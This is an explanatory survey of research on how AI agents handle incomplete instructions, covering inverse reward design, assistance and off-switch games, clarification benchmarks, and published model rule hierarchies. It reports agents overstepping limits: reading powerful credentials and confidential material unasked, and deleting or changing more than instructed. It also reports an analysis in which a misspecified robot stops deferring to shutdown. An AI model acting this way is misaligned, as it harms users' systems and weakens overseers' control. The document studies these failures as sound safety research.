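An agent can also allow for omissions by asking why its author wrote what they did. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the author chose it because it produced good behaviour in the situations the author considered, which they represent by a training environment. If *w* is a possible true reward and *v* is the stated one, Bayes' rule gives

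P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*v* | *w*, training environment) × P(*w*)

The first factor on the right is large if an agent that followed *v* in the training environment would have done well under *w*. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards can include ones the author couldn't have stated.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a grid called Lavaland. Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training map has grass and dirt but no lava, so she doesn't think about lava, which the real map does contain.

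Suppose Alice gives 20 points for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for each step and another 3 for each square of grass. If grass were harmless, this reward would have sent Rob on pointless detours around the training map, and Alice would probably have chosen a different one. Her choice is therefore evidence that grass is bad. But the training map has no lava, so Rob would behave the same way and do equally well there whatever lava was worth. Her reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and Rob should remain as uncertain about it as before.

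On the real map, the short route takes 6 steps and crosses three squares of lava, while the dirt route takes 10 steps. Alice's reward, taken literally, gives the lava route 14 points and the dirt route 10. Suppose Rob thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or 5 points a square. The lava route is then worth −1, 14 or 29 points, which still averages 14, so uncertainty alone doesn't keep him out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. If Rob judges each route by its worst plausible value, he compares −1 with 10 and takes the dirt route.

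In two of the four versions of the experiment, Rob had a detector for each type of terrain. In the other two, he had no lava detector and had to reason from raw observations, but he still avoided lava. The results without the detector are more convincing, because a designer who hadn't foreseen lava would be unlikely to install a detector for it.

If the unfamiliar red squares turned out to be carpet, Rob's caution would have wasted four steps, and in a wholly unfamiliar building he might find no route he was willing to take. The method also requires knowing which situations the author had in mind. Alice's training map records these, but a one-line instruction does not.

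### Learning the objective while acting

Rob has to interpret a reward that Alice has finished writing, but in an *assistance game* the agent can learn what the person wants during the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. Both know the initial probability of each possible reward, and the robot updates its beliefs as it watches what the human does. Unlike a goal-conditioned policy, which receives *g* as an input, this robot has to infer much of *g* from *o*.

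A person who knows that the robot is learning may act differently from someone working alone. They might put the first plate on the correct shelf slowly and in full view, even if another job is more urgent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes earlier work showing that in the best pairs of strategies, the human chooses actions partly to teach and the robot interprets them with that in mind. These strategies are too slow to compute exactly at run time. Most earlier experiments used small grids and around ten or fewer reward parameters, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains assistants for a building game with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a version of the problem in which the human and assistant interact repeatedly.

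A single decision can show the benefit of asking. A robot arrives with coffee and finds papers covering the desk. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner would like it to move them, which would be worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that moving them would ruin their order, which would lose 10 points. Moving them is worth 2 points on average, and leaving them is worth 0. If the robot asks and the owner always answers correctly, it moves them only when the owner would like it to, for an average of 6 points.

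Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and an interruption costs *c* points. Asking is then worth 6 − 10*e* − *c*, so the robot should ask if

10*e* + *c* < 4

If the penalty for interrupting the owner is 1 point, asking is worthwhile as long as the owner is wrong less than 30% of the time. The robot gains from asking only if it is uncertain, the answer could change what it does, the owner is reliable enough and the penalty is small enough. The rule is the same as for any other computation or observation, except that the information comes from a person.

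Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell applied this reasoning to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). If a robot is uncertain about what a person wants, and the person switches it off only when its plan is bad, the robot does better by leaving the off switch working.

This depends on the robot having roughly the right model of the person. Suppose its designers left out the possibility that people care about the order of their papers, so it is 99% sure that the owner wants them moved. The real probability is still 60%, and the owner answers wrongly 5% of the time. The robot calculates that moving the papers is worth 9.8 points and asking 9.4, so it doesn't ask. In fact, moving them is worth 2 points and asking 5.5. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), showing that errors in the set of rewards a robot considers can remove its reason to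 obey a shutdown command. Uncertainty about the objective therefore protects people only against mistakes the designers allowed for.

People can also make the robot's job harder. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies partners who may not act optimally, and shows that an agent can learn the shared reward efficiently when its own behaviour strongly affects what happens next. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that when a robot helps several people, some may misrepresent their preferences to get a larger share of its help. In the paper's model, people demonstrate what they want by choosing it, so anyone who exaggerates has to accept worse choices in the meantime, which reduces the incentive to exaggerate.

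### How language-model agents handle incomplete instructions

Researchers have recently tested whether language-model agents ask for clarification when they should. They usually take a task that agents can do, remove some information from the instructions, and compare how well agents do with and without a chance to ask.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 285 incomplete versions of office, software and tool-use tasks. Agents could ask questions of another language model, which played the user and answered only about the missing information. The table gives some results for 100 tool-use tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

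| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Scores fall from the first column to the second partly because Pu and colleagues deliberately made half of these 100 tasks ones that agents always failed without the missing information. The recovery is more informative. When they could ask questions, Opus, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet regained more than half of what they had lost, but no model in the table got back to its original score. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%.

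*Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that unnecessary questions about software tasks take up the user's time and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers. A good agent therefore has to recognise when important information is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents either a full description of a software problem or a summary that left out most of the detail. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries and asked needlessly for 8% of the full descriptions. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions in nearly every case, including for 93% of the full descriptions, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. These models are now old, but the differences between them show that telling an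 agent to ask isn't enough by itself.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full descriptions, and Llama reached 54%. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked about 50% more questions than Sonnet 4 to get a similar amount of information.

Developers can train models to ask better questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is two bits. Their small model outperformed the strongest existing method they tested, which used a larger model, but the tests involved answering questions, not carrying out long tasks.

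Agents are more likely to notice some gaps in their instructions than others. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded if the agent completed the intended task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any left out of its instructions.

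| Instructions | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

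Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as failing. To estimate how agents would have done with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the average result for the same agent and task under complete instructions. The estimated success rate for tasks with missing goals rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, overtaking the 31.6% for tasks with ambiguous goals. Agents asked more often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. This fits Pu and colleagues' remark that vague wording can lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions.

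The same estimate raised success with missing constraints only to 3.2%, because agents hardly ever asked about them. An agent can't get far without a goal, but it can finish the job without knowing a constraint and may have no sign that anything is wrong. The finished work may not show the problem either. In one task, a DeepSeek model produced identical reports in 12 runs, although it had opened confidential material in some of those runs.

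No agent can be expected to obey every rule that nobody has told it, so the zero in the last row is less damning than it looks. The testers had also put restricted tools alongside the useful ones, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents would break unstated rules in ordinary work. But a careful employee would follow some of the rules without being told. In a task that involved creating storage space, for example, an agent read the account's most powerful credentials when nothing forbade it. A rule against doing so is the kind of implied term that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to supply.

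A wrong guess can do permanent damage when the agent controls working computer systems. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much harm a mistake could do. The agents could act without confirmation. Across five combinations of model and harness, they changed the wrong thing or more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

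How precisely the instruction named its target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and stayed within scope. With the vaguest description, such as "the old one" when several things were old, 9% were. Agents acted almost as often in high-risk cases (64.0%) as in low-risk ones (65.5%), although the rule for asking implies that an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more harm.

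The harness affected how often agents asked. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and in 10.5% of runs in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they didn't test this separately.

### Standing rules and the gaps between them

The companies that train language models publish general rules for what their models should do when instructions conflict or don't cover a situation. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its December 2025 version, ranks instructions by source. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them while the model is in use. System rules come next, and OpenAI can adjust them but its customers can't. Instructions from developers who build products on the model follow, then those from users. Guidelines, such as a default tone or format, rank lowest, and users and developers can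 change them implicitly. Text in web pages, files and tool results has no authority of its own.

High-ranking rules limit what a task can contain, and guidelines fill in what the task leaves unspecified. If a firm forbids its coding agent to touch the customer database, for example, that rule overrides a user's request to delete old customer records. But if the user asks for answers in rhyme, the request overrides the default style.

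Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also has a few absolute prohibitions. Beyond these, Claude is generally meant to trust Anthropic more than the businesses that deploy it, and those businesses more than users, but this ranking isn't strict. For example, a business can restrict what Claude does for users, but can't stop Claude from telling them what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

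OpenAI and Anthropic both leave matters that no instruction covers to the model's judgement of what people would want. OpenAI asks its models to consider the likely intention behind a request and to weigh how much harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking a question. In conversation, a model should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious. Anthropic wants Claude to help within the spirit of a business's instructions, so if a business has set Claude up to support one software product, Claude can usually still answer a customer's general programming question. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to ask questions without stopping work, to keep its choices reversible and to be most ready to pause just before a destructive action.

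A business can change how often an agent asks questions with a single sentence of instruction. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was in a live session, waiting to answer questions, or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, the model asked 266 questions when the user was waiting and 124 when the user was busy. Being able to ask raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one.

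These documents describe what the companies want, and a model may have learned something different in training. The agents Ji and colleagues tested, including models from both companies, were hardly more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. Ji and colleagues recommend training models to ask about unclear targets and giving them an easy way to ask. They also suggest that the operating system block the most destructive commands or require a person to confirm them, whatever the model has concluded. Somebody still has to list those commands in advance, but that list is much shorter than a list of everything a user might forget to mention.
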